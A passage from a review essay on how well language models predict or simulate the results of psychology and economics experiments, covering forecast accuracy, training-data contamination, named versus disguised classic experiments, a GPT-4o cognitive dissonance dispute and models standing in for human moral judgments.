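GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects, which it overestimated by a factor of about two. A correlation does not reflect this error, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. In an earlier version of the paper from 2024, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), the team had to multiply the predictions by 0.56 to fit the data, so a predicted difference of 0.20 would mean a real one of about 0.11. GPT-4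 was therefore useful for judging which of two messages would work better, but less so for judging whether either would have a noticeable effect.

The *Nature* paper also covers 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many interventions, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower for these, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. One likely reason they were lower is that the interventions in a megastudy usually share a goal, such as raising vaccination rates, and often have similar effects. Ranking them is harder than telling a strong effect in one experiment from a weak effect in another.

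### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

In the 2024 version, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.74 for published studies and 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training text. The final paper also reports high correlations for studies that nobody had published or posted online by the training cutoff. If GPT-4 had only been repeating results from its training text, its accuracy should have been much lower for these studies.

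The higher figure for unpublished studies does not mean that GPT-4 is better at experiments it has not read about. A correlation also depends on how much the true effects differ from one another. If every prediction equals the true effect plus an unrelated error, then

r = s ÷ √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e is the standard deviation of the errors. With errors of 0.10, r is 0.90 when the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.21, and 0.74 when it is 0.11. GPT-4 could have been equally accurate on both groups of studies if the effects in the unpublished group were more varied.

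The comparison rules out recall of the particular result, but GPT-4's training data probably included reports of similar experiments. For example, a new study of whether a personal story persuades people more than statistics would have many published predecessors. GPT-4 may also have learned from ordinary writing how people react to stories and statistics. The cutoff comparison cannot distinguish between these two sources.

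Shared intuition also remains a possible explanation, and the human forecasts make it more plausible. The volunteers had not seen the results either, yet their pooled guesses were about as accurate as GPT-4's. Common sense about how Americans respond to survey questions is evidently enough to predict the results in this archive well.

Training a model on human answers can improve its predictions for new experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on data from 210 experiments with 400,491 participants. On studies left out of the training, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% more closely. This is further evidence that models learn patterns that carry over from one experiment to another. But a model can match the overall distribution of answers and still get the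 difference between two conditions wrong, and that difference determines whether it has reproduced a finding that failed to replicate.

### A forecast that laypeople could match

In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked language models for direct forecasts of unpublished results from a large project on anger at work. In an earlier study, people had seen angry men as competent and deserving of status but reacted badly to angry women. The project repeated that study and added 26 new designs on the same idea, with 7,665 participants in 23 countries.

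Each participant saw a man or a woman respond to a workplace incident, with or without anger, and rated that person on six traits, such as warmth, competence and dominance. Comparing the angry and non-angry versions on each trait, for each of the four combinations of the participant's gender and that of the person shown, gives 24 effects. Lippert and colleagues described the project to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asked for all 24 effect sizes in a single prompt, and repeated the prompt 50 times. They averaged the answers, leaving out seven unusable ones from GPT-3.5. A group of 119 researchers had already made forecasts, and two groups of students later made theirs.

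| Averaged forecast | Correlation with the real effects | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Students, first group | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Students, second group | 0.84 | 0.17 |

The students made these forecasts before they had any help from a chatbot or the internet. Individually, they forecast poorly, with an average correlation of 0.38. Averaging their answers cancelled much of the noise and raised the first group's correlation above GPT-4's. The students' squared errors were much larger, so GPT-4 estimated the size of the effects more accurately. But a hundred or so students could collectively guess the pattern that produced its correlation of 0.89.

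Anger affects how warm people seem differently from how dominant they seem, and Lippert and colleagues attribute the high correlations largely to differences of this kind. The researchers expected participants to react badly to angry women, as the earlier study had found, but this gender bias did not reliably appear.

A high correlation could hide the same mistake in a model. Suppose the true effects depend only on the trait and have a standard deviation of 0.34. A forecaster gets every trait right but wrongly adds 0.17 to each effect for male targets and subtracts 0.17 for female ones. The forecasts would still have a correlation of 0.89 with the true effects and an average squared error of 0.17², or 0.03. GPT-4 had the same scores, so a forecaster could do as well as GPT-4 while predicting a gender bias that the project did not find.

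This part of the work also calls for some caution because the team did not preregister it and already knew the results when it wrote the prompt. But the team used only one prompt, which limited its ability to steer the model towards the right answer.

### Recent results and unfamiliar questions

Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, got a much worse result from the same two generations of model, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both reproduced patterns of cultural bias that researchers had already found in large collections of text, but neither successfully predicted new results that were absent from the training data.

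Recall could explain this contrast, but the two tasks also differ in ways other than whether the results were known. Cultural biases in text are associations between words, which a language model could reproduce without having read any papers about them.

Lehr and colleagues describe the data that the models failed to predict as highly novel. Most of the experiments in the *Nature* archive probably tested familiar questions, even when their results were new. They measured how Americans respond to the kinds of messages and questions that are common in the models' training data. The most natural way to reconcile the two papers is that GPT-4 could predict new results on familiar questions but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, using results published after a model's training data ends rules out recall, but gives little indication of how well the model would predict tests of surprising hypotheses.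 Many of the findings that failed to replicate were surprising when they came out.

### Newer models forecasting economics trials

The models in those studies are several generations old. Vivalt (2026) tested six newer ones in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, using trials whose results first appeared in 2026. The models forecast the effects from the researchers' plans for each trial, without internet access. One question, for example, was how several pricing schemes would change the probability that a shop visitor buys something. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all on randomised trials.

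All six models can be compared on the 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May 2026. Errors are measured in standard deviations of the outcome, then squared and averaged so that each paper counts equally.

| Forecast | Latest training data | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
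| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Always zero | | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | | 0.035 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting no effect. Part of the remaining error arises because a trial's reported effect differs from the true effect by chance. Vivalt corrects for this by subtracting the squared standard error of each reported effect from the squared forecast error. On the questions where this correction was possible, GPT-6 Astra's error was 62% lower than the error from always predicting no effect.

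The dates in the table also help check whether the models were recalling results. Results sometimes leak through talks and drafts in the months before a paper appears, which would favor models with later cutoffs. But Opus 4.6 did as well as Opus 4.8, whose training data ran five months later. GPT-5.1 has the earliest cutoff and did worst, but it is also a generally weaker model.

Vivalt searched for early disclosures of each trial's results and excluded papers where any turned up. Vivalt also told the models to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the remaining papers but some for the excluded ones, so the check could catch a leak. Every model still outperformed the average-effect benchmark after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those that a model had forecast most accurately.

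These forecasts were much less exaggerated than GPT-4's simulations. For the three newest models, the lines of best fit between forecasts and results had slopes of 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 would be ideal. The improvement may come from better models, from asking for a forecast instead of simulating participants, or from the change of subject. Determining which would require running both methods on the same experiments.

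The models also gave a range for each effect that was meant to contain the reported result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, it did so in 75–83% of cases, and results with wider ranges were harder to predict. Someone checking published findings could use these ranges to spot reported effects that fall far outside them, but about one result in five should fall outside its range even when nothing is wrong.

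### Large studies contain few false findings

Accurate forecasts of these experiments are weak evidence about findings like those that failed in Many Labs 2, because the two sets of results were produced differently. The experiments in the *Nature* archive averaged about 1,700 participants. Split into two equal groups, a sample that size needs an effect of only about 0.1 standard deviations for significance, compared with 0.8 in a study of 27. Large effects that arise by chance in small studies would rarely arise in studies this large. The researchers also preregistered their analyses, and some of the studies were unpublished, so journals could not have selected those for striking results.

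The original studies behind the failures in Many Labs 2 generally lacked these safeguards. The false findings among them are a selection of cases where someone's intuition was wrong but seemed to be confirmed. A model that shares people's intuitions can be right about most ordinary experiments and still be wrong about most of these findings.

Correlation is also the wrong measure for false findings. Their true effects are all close to zero, so s in the formula is close to zero, and even an excellent forecaster would have a low r. The echo rate is the useful measure, and to estimate it researchers need many failed findings whose failures the model has not read about.

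### Identifying effects that need replication

Ashokkumar and colleagues list three possible uses for model predictions: pilot testing, choosing between interventions, and identifying effects that need replication. They used their archives to assess the third. For this use, a published effect deserves another look if it is much larger than the model predicts. Saynova and colleagues similarly tried to flag weak findings by simulating the original participants, but here the size of the prediction matters as well as its significance.

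How much a prediction should change anyone's mind depends on how precise the original study was. If the published effect d has a standard error s, the prediction m has a standard error e, and their errors are independent, the best combined estimate is

(d/s² + m/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

The cleansing experiment with 27 people found a d of 1.02, with a standard error of about 0.4. If a model had predicted no effect with a standard error of 0.15, close to GPT-6 Astra's typical error in the economics trials, combining the two would lower the estimate to 0.13. In a study of 1,700 people, the standard error is about 0.05, so the same prediction would lower an effect of 0.20 only to 0.18.

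Predictions are therefore most valuable for small studies, where the published evidence is weakest. But the collections used to measure their accuracy consist mostly of large or carefully planned studies, so the standard error for small studies may be far larger than 0.15.

The assumption of independent errors is an even bigger problem for published work. A model that has read the original paper may predict a large effect because the paper reported one. Combining that prediction with the paper's result would count the same 27 people twice and make the false finding look better supported. If the researchers' expectations influenced how they analysed their data, and the model has the same expectations, the two estimates will also tend to be wrong in the same direction.

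### Forecasting the replication itself

Another approach is to ask the model whether a given paper will replicate. Here the model can read the original paper, including the results, but must not have seen the outcome of the replication.

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, tested this with trading programs, which are not language models. They trained the programs on the outcomes of 402 earlier replications, including those from Many Labs 2. For each paper, the programs receive 41 features, such as the strength of the statistical evidence, the authors' records and the standing of the journal. Each program represents one past paper and bets that a new paper will have the same outcome, but only if the new paper's features are similar enough and the price is acceptable.

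The programs trade against people in a prediction market. Traders buy contracts that pay out if the finding replicates or if it does not, and the price serves as the forecast. Under the standard version of the pricing rule the team used, the price of a "will replicate" contract, as a share of its payout, is

exp(q₁/b) ÷ (exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₀/b))

where q₁ and q₀ are the numbers of "will replicate" and "will not replicate" contracts sold, and b controls how far each trade moves the price. If b is 100 and traders have bought 50 more contracts for success than for failure, the market puts the chance of replication at 62%.

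Chakravorti and colleagues ran 12-hour prediction markets on 30 replications whose outcomes were not yet public. The human traders received the full paper and $25 for each market. Markets with both people and programs generally did as well as or better than markets with programs alone, except in marketing and education. Each of the six fields had only five papers, so one or two unusual papers could account for either exception.

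These programs check for signs of weak research, which can be found even when a hypothesis sounds plausible. They have no model of how people behave, so their errors should differ from those of a language model that relies on plausibility, and the two could complement each other.

All 30 replications came from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. SCORE also produced the 2026 estimate that about half of papers replicate. One of its aims was to teach AI systems to recognise papers that will not replicate. The New York Times (2026) reported in April that the SCORE team found these systems' predictions to be better than random but far from perfect.

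The SCORE outcomes are now public, so they are a clean test only for models trained before their release. GPT-6 Astra's training text runs to the end of April 2026 and may include some of them. A fair test of that model would require replications that finished after that date, or whose results the researchers have kept private.

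## Famous experiments named, disguised and altered

Researchers can also limit the role of memory without waiting for new experiments, by changing one part of a famous experiment at a time and seeing which changes make its effect appear or disappear. A model that shows the effect only in the textbook version probably relies on familiar content. If the effect appears only when the prompt names the experiment, the model may have learned how participants are supposed to behave but not behave that way unprompted.

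Most of these tests use effects that people do show, so they can reveal where a simulated effect comes from but not whether a model reproduces findings that failed to replicate. The exception is a test of whether GPT-4o changes its opinions more after writing an essay it was "free" to refuse than after writing one it was told to write. Psychologists long believed that people do this, but 39 laboratories looked for the effect and did not find it.

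### Four versions of each experiment

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, introduces PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments that each come in four versions. The prompt either names the experiment, for example by telling the model it is taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, or presents the task as routine. The task is either the textbook one or an invented one with the same structure. Bose wrote the invented tasks to share as little wording and content as possible with the models' likely training text, but nobody outside the companies that trained the models can check what that text contains.

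Each version ran with no persona, with an agreeable one and with a disagreeable one. The agreeable persona was a single sentence describing someone warm and cooperative who values group harmony highly. The disagreeable one described someone skeptical and independent-minded who is comfortable disagreeing with others. The temperature was 0.7 throughout, and most results are based on 120 to 160 answers per combination.

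### The Asch line test

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched a reference line. The answer was obvious, but several actors posing as participants first gave the same wrong answer aloud. Bose uses an estimate that people go along with the group about 37% of the time.

In the model version, five scripted speakers write the same wrong answer in a shared transcript before the model replies. The invented version replaces the lines with strings of symbols. The table shows how often each model, without a persona, followed the group. OpenAI released the largest model, gpt-oss-120B, for anyone to download.

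| Model | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |

Naming the experiment made no difference to the Llama models, but it made gpt-oss-120B, which otherwise never conformed, conform more than twice as often as people. In its answers, gpt-oss-120B wrote the correct length and then wrote that it would follow the group, so it had not misread the lines.

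Asch's participants did not know that the experiment was about conformity, so the unnamed version is the closer comparison with people. In that version, none of the three models reproduced the conformity effect, one of the best known in social psychology.

The named effect fell by about half when the content was invented. Familiar content therefore seems to have contributed, unless the two tasks also differed in some other way that mattered. The remaining 39% could still come from recall, because the name alone could remind the model of what Asch found, so disguising an experiment's content does little to rule out memory if the prompt names the experiment.

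An agreeable persona made Llama 3.3 70B behave much more like human participants. With that persona and the experiment named, the model conformed in 46% of the textbook trials, not far from the human figure. A researcher who ran only the textbook version could have reported a successful replication, but in the invented version the rate was 4%. For gpt-oss-120B, switching to the invented version lowered the rate only from 97% to 86%. The comparison between models is imperfect because the Llama models sometimes got the symbol task wrong even without a group to follow, with error rates of up to 10%. The agreeable persona is also close to an instruction to agree. The disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models.

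### Anchoring, framing and sunk costs

Bose ran the other experiments only on gpt-oss-120B. The table gives three of the results from runs without a persona. In each row, 0 means no effect.

| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
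| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In an anchoring experiment, people see an arbitrary number before they estimate a quantity, and their estimates move towards that number. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B gave the answer it had learned, and the anchor had no effect. When the quantities were invented, its estimates were roughly equal to the anchor.

By supplying the facts, the training text thus removed an effect that people show, which is the opposite of the usual worry about contamination. The result for invented quantities is not clearly a bias either, because, as Bose points out, the anchor was the only information in the prompt. People usually know a little about the quantity and adjust partway from the anchor. Questions on which a model has partial information would make a fairer comparison, but Bose has not yet run them.

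Framing experiments offer a sure option and a gamble, and describe the outcomes either as gains or as losses. The textbook example concerns a disease outbreak, and describes the options by how many people would be saved or by how many would die. People choose the sure option about 50 percentage points more often when the text describes gains. In the unnamed versions, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the sure option under both descriptions, as did many of the models that Liu and colleagues tested. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option in 99% of runs for gains and 38% for losses.

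The named effect was larger for the invented scenario, a failure in a fictional logistics system, than for the textbook disease problem. If the model had been retrieving the published percentages for the disease problem, the textbook version should have shown the larger effect. The model could still have learned how framing experiments generally turn out and applied this to new content. The difference between the two versions is also weak evidence by itself, because each used only one scenario.

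People are more willing to continue a failing project if they have sunk costs, meaning money or effort they have already put in and cannot recover. But gpt-oss-120B showed almost no such tendency in any version or with any persona, so naming a famous experiment is not always enough to produce its result. One reason may be that the prompt left little to decide, because it stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A less one-sided description might have made the effect more likely to appear.

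### Refusals and failed transfers

In the fifth experiment, researchers divide people into groups on a trivial basis, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and then ask them to share out points. People tend to favour their own group. Without a persona, gpt-oss-120B often refused to take part, and the refusal rate depended on the version of the experiment.

| | Unnamed | Named |
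|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky groups | 14% | 24% |
| Invented groups, assigned by coin flip | 19% | 10% |

With either persona, the model refused at most 4.4% of the time. In the named versions, the remaining answers showed some favouritism, though less than people show. Refusals removed a different share of the answers in each condition, so the remaining answers are hard to compare.

Bose nearly missed this result. The software searched for refusals by their wording but did not recognise the curly apostrophes in the model's text, so it recorded the refusals as unreadable answers. Many teams, including both that ran the Many Labs 2 experiments on models, discard unusable answers. If those answers are mostly refusals and come mostly from one condition, discarding them can create or hide an effect.

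Two more experiments did not work as intended. One tested whether people are more likely to grant a request from someone who has just done them a favour. The agreeable persona always granted it and the disagreeable one almost never did, with or without the favour. A persona can therefore hide the effect an experiment is meant to measure, which is also a risk for silicon sampling because it relies on personas.

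The other experiment tested the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose compared the model's estimates with the actual share of runs that gave the same answer. The runs were much more uniform than people are, so the model seemed to underestimate agreement by 4 to 19 percentage points. This reversal in PsyAgentBench probably comes from the scoring. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both reproduced the human effect in the traffic-ticket study, which instead compares runs that gave different answers.

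### Does the name work as an instruction?

Telling a model that it is in a conformity experiment may amount to asking it to conform. Bose accepts this as a possible alternative to the explanation that the model recognises the experiment and reproduces the expected result. The framing result is harder to explain this way, because the word "framing" does not indicate which option to choose in each version. The model must have used some information about how such experiments usually turn out.

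Bose proposes giving the model the wrong name for the experiment, such as by calling the line test an anchoring study. If the model still conformed, mentioning a psychology experiment would be enough to cause conformity, but if it stopped, the effect would depend on the specific name. Another proposed test leaves out the name but adds other clues to the experiment's identity.

Naming cannot explain every echo in the earlier studies, since the movie-star prompt that Park and colleagues used, for instance, gave the question and the answer format without naming a study. The results suggest a risk in Gui and Toubia's advice to describe the whole experimental design in the prompt. A description can identify a famous experiment almost as clearly as its name does, and for a failed finding this might turn a null result into an echo. PsyAgentBench cannot show how often that would happen, because its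 experiments all concern well-known effects that Bose treats as real in people.

Four of the five main experiments also used a single model, and the Asch test shows how much models can differ. Some effects appeared only when the experiment was named, some appeared with or without the name, and some never appeared, but this pattern may be specific to gpt-oss-120B.

### Can models name the source themselves?

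*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise experiments without being told what they are. It covers 258 experiments from 100 papers on everyday reasoning, including judgments about blame, other people's intentions and physical events. The researchers ran 50 models ten times on every question and measured the fit to people by R², the squared correlation between the average human and model answers. The best model reached 0.59 on experiments presented as text. Splitting the human participants into two halves gave an estimated reliability of 0.93.

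To look for contamination, Wu and colleagues showed the models an experiment's materials and asked for the title of the paper, without internet access.

| Model | Exact titles | Correlation between title recall and fit to people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 of 175 (16.6%) | 0.11 (p = 0.18) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 of 175 (10.3%) | 0.12 (p = 0.11) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 of 175 (2.9%) | 0.10 (p = 0.23) |

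Models that anyone can download recalled the exact title in only 0.1% of cases on average. The last column uses a measure that gives partial credit when the recalled title is close to the real one. Better recall did not significantly improve the fit for any of the three models.

However, all three correlations are slightly positive. With roughly 150 experiments, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value from about −0.05 to 0.26, so recognition could still help a little, though it is unlikely to explain most of the fit. Asking for a title is also a demanding test, because a model could have learned an experiment's result without being able to name the paper. The models in *HumanStudy-Bench* usually identified its classic studies, which suggests that recognition depends heavily on fame.

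Wu and colleagues also repeated 15 randomly chosen experiments with 521 new people. The new averages matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experiments that replicate this well are a weak test of whether models reproduce findings that failed to replicate. The recognition test shows that knowing the source helps little on sound findings, but a remembered result might have more influence where human behaviour gives the model no other reason to produce the effect.

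### Free choice and cognitive dissonance

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs or acting against one's beliefs. In 1957, Leon Festinger published the theory that people reduce this discomfort by changing what they think. In Harvard University's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of smokers who hear that smoking is dangerous. Instead of quitting, they may question the evidence or recall a grandmother who chain-smokes at 90.

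The standard laboratory test has people write an essay against their own opinion. People ordered to write it can blame the order, but those who believe they were free to refuse have no such excuse, so the theory predicts that their opinion will move towards the essay. In an influential 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, with ten people per condition, the effect size was d = 2.40. Reviews that pooled many such studies found a typical effect of 0.5 to 0.8.

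*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test based on the 1983 experiment, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most laboratories, the students read that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees, which nearly all of them opposed. Two groups wrote arguments for the rise, believing that a university committee would read them. The experimenter reminded one group that taking part was voluntary and simply told the other to begin. A third group, also reminded that taking part was voluntary, proposed other topics for future committees to consider.

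The students then rated their support for the policy from 1 to 9. Most had already rated it in a survey at least a week earlier.

| Essay and instruction | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy (1–9) | Change since the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| For the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

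The reminder clearly made students feel freer, but it did not change their opinions. The choice effect was d = −0.03, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.10 to 0.04) excludes even the smaller estimate from the earlier reviews. Arguing for the policy, however, left students slightly more supportive of it than those who wrote about other topics (d = 0.26).

The study therefore failed to replicate the claim about choice, but it did find that writing an essay can shift opinions. Vaidis and colleagues do not conclude that dissonance theory as a whole is false. Students who wrote in favor of the policy felt more uncomfortable than those who wrote about other topics, as the theory predicts. But reminding them of their freedom did not add to the discomfort, and those who felt worst tended to support the policy less. The students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments for it.

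Defenders of the original finding can point to differences in procedure. Croyle and Cooper selected only people who opposed the policy in question, and many of the new sessions took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, with masks and extra distance. But several of the laboratories had found the effect before, and the results did not vary significantly between laboratories.

### GPT-4o and the Putin essays

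In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a similar test. In the first of two preregistered studies, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on the normal distribution. The researchers then told it that the next task was unrelated and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point questions, using its broad knowledge of Putin and the world instead of the essay.

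Even so, the favourable essay raised the ratings by d = 2.16 and the hostile essay lowered them by d = 1.80, both compared with the statistics essay.

The second study, with 900 runs, also varied whether GPT-4o had a choice. In half the runs, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that they already had more of one kind and would find the other more useful. In the rest, they ordered it to write a particular essay. The table gives the average rating of Putin in standard deviations from the overall average.

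| Essay | Ordered | "Freely chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Free choice raised GPT-4o's ratings after a favourable essay (d = 0.98) and lowered them after a hostile essay (d = 0.25). The effects differed in size partly because the free-choice wording also slightly raised the control ratings. Measured from the matching control condition, the shift was about a third larger under free choice for both essays, and both increases were significant. About three-quarters of the free-choice shift therefore appeared even when GPT-4o had no choice.

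Lehr and colleagues had predicted that choice would make no difference, since a language model presumably has no sense of itself as an agent. They interpret the result as a functional analogue of a humanlike self, but leave open whether the mechanism resembles the human one. To check whether GPT-4o wrote better essays when it "chose" them, they had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays for quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the choice effect.

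GPT-4o showed the original choice effect, which did not appear among the thousands of people in the 39-laboratory study by Vaidis and colleagues. The match is looser than for the Many Labs 2 experiments, because the topic, the wording and the control task all differed, and no large group of people has taken the Putin version. But the effect is "humanlike" only in that it matches the older literature, since the newer evidence suggests that people's opinions do not depend on whether they felt free to refuse.

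### The dispute over context

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argue that the result can be explained without assuming the model has a self. A model produces each answer from all the preceding text, known as the context window. A favourable essay in that text could make favourable ratings more likely, no matter who wrote the essay.

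The researchers tested this by repeating the first study through the chat website, through the interface that programmers use, and with the entire exchange in a single message. In some runs GPT-4o wrote the essay, and in others the user pasted it into the prompt. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay whoever supplied it and in all three set-ups.

This is strong evidence that the basic essay effect does not require the model to have written anything. It does not directly address choice, because Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study. Lehr and colleagues had already allowed that context might have an effect, and they based their main argument on the second study, where the wording about choice changed the size of the shift. Cummins and colleagues reply that small changes in a prompt often alter a model's output in surprising ways, and that there is no evidence this change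 is different.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny that they treated GPT-4o as sentient and say they claimed only that it mimics dissonance. They also present new data that, in their view, invalidate the evidence against them.

Both sides could be right about part of the result. Any effect of a prompt must arise in the context window, so citing the context window does not explain why the words "freely choose" had the effect they did.

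### Why the wording about choice might matter

GPT-4o may have been recalling how people behave in these experiments. Most psychology textbooks discuss dissonance, and Lehr and colleagues used an instruction typical of the human studies. The model could have learned that people who freely write such an essay change their minds, and continued the text accordingly, without remembering any one paper.

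The wording could also have been a cue. A reader learns more about an author's opinions from an essay the author chose to write than from one that somebody ordered. If GPT-4o was in effect predicting how the essay's author would rate Putin, a stronger shift after a free choice is a sensible inference that requires no knowledge of dissonance research. Gui and Toubia's grocery experiments had a similar problem.

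An incidental difference in wording could also explain the result, since Lehr and colleagues describe only one kind of free-choice instruction and one kind of order. Testing several paraphrases of each would help rule this out. A second test could combine the two disputed factors by having the user supply the essay and tell the model that the essay's author either chose the topic or had to write about it. If the choice effect remained when the author was a stranger, inference about the author would explain it better than consistency in the model.

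A different way of simulating these experiments gave a result closer to Bose's. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used prompts to lead simulated people through the reasoning steps of three theories of attitude change. A minimal version without those steps, built for comparison, showed no attitude change in any experimental condition. The contrast with GPT-4o's large shifts suggests that the effect depends on how researchers set up the simulation. When the prompt contains a theory and the simulated person behaves as the theory predicts, the result shows that the theory can generate the behaviour, but it is not new evidence that people behave that way.

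### Priming

A priming experiment tests whether something people have just read or seen influences what they do next. One example is the finding about goals and an orderly world, which failed to replicate in Many Labs 2. The few effects that models showed there were small and went in both directions, which suggests trivial differences more than a shared memory of the finding.

Pictures had larger effects in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (Ong, 2026). Ong showed six models that accept images either kind or aggressive scenes before they played a game in which each player can cooperate with or betray the other. Five betrayed significantly more often after the aggressive scenes (d = 0.75 to 1.97). For GPT-4o, a d of 1.31 meant an increase from 0.6 to 3.2 betrayals in 200 rounds, or 1.3 percentage points. Ong did not test people on the same task,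 so these effects cannot count as echoes.

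## Model answers in place of human moral judgment

AI developers use large numbers of human moral judgments to train and test their models, and other models can produce similar judgments much more cheaply. How much it matters if a model reproduces failed findings depends on what its judgments are used for. Most failed findings are about small changes of setting that supposedly make people judge or act differently, whereas most tests of models' moral judgment measure whether models rate a list of different acts roughly as people do.

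### The case for substitution

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, July 2023) compared people's moral judgments with those of the same version of GPT-3.5 that Park and colleagues tested. The 464 scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. Given 16 examples, GPT-3.5 rated each scenario from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

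The researchers had doubted that a model could do this. They suggest that moral judgments depend heavily on a few features that a model can easily detect in text, such as an intentional act, some damage and a vulnerable victim. They also checked that GPT-3.5 had not simply memorised the scenarios. The model did worse when intuitions compete. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

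Dillion and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote" and did not propose replacing people altogether. They recommended using models to try out ideas, to pilot questions and to check whether a finding is robust after collecting data from people. The tendency of models to repeat published findings is most dangerous in the last of these uses.

### Similar words, different meanings

Schröder and colleagues tested whether this agreement holds when small edits change the meaning of a scenario. They reworded 30 of the 464 scenarios, sometimes changing a single letter. For example, someone cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him" in the original and "to shave him" in the reworded version. Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

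Four models each rated both versions ten times. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change between versions, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
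| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

When "shaving" replaced "shaming" in the beard scenario, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Because the model's answers hardly varied, even this 0.08-point difference gives an effect size (d) of about 0.65, so a researcher who looked only at d could conclude that the new wording had substantially changed the model's ratings.

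Schröder and colleagues print the ratings for every pair, so readers can compare the shifts directly. GPT-4o-mini's rating moved in the same direction as people's in 24 of the 30 pairs, and the correlation between the two sets of shifts is 0.48. But most of the original ratings were near the ends of the scale, where almost any change is towards the middle, so the agreement on direction is weak evidence of understanding.

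A model that barely reacts to a change in the text will miss real effects, but it will also seldom produce large false ones. These results are therefore more a reason to distrust simulated participants in general than evidence that they reproduce failed findings.

### A reply with clearer scenarios

In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) replied that some of the reworded scenarios, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten," made little sense to people either. They wrote new versions of 72 of the original scenarios, changing features such as the harm done or the actor's intention, and collected ratings from 727 people. Ratings from four models, including GPT-5, correlated with people's ratings at 0.97 to 0.98 on the original scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones.

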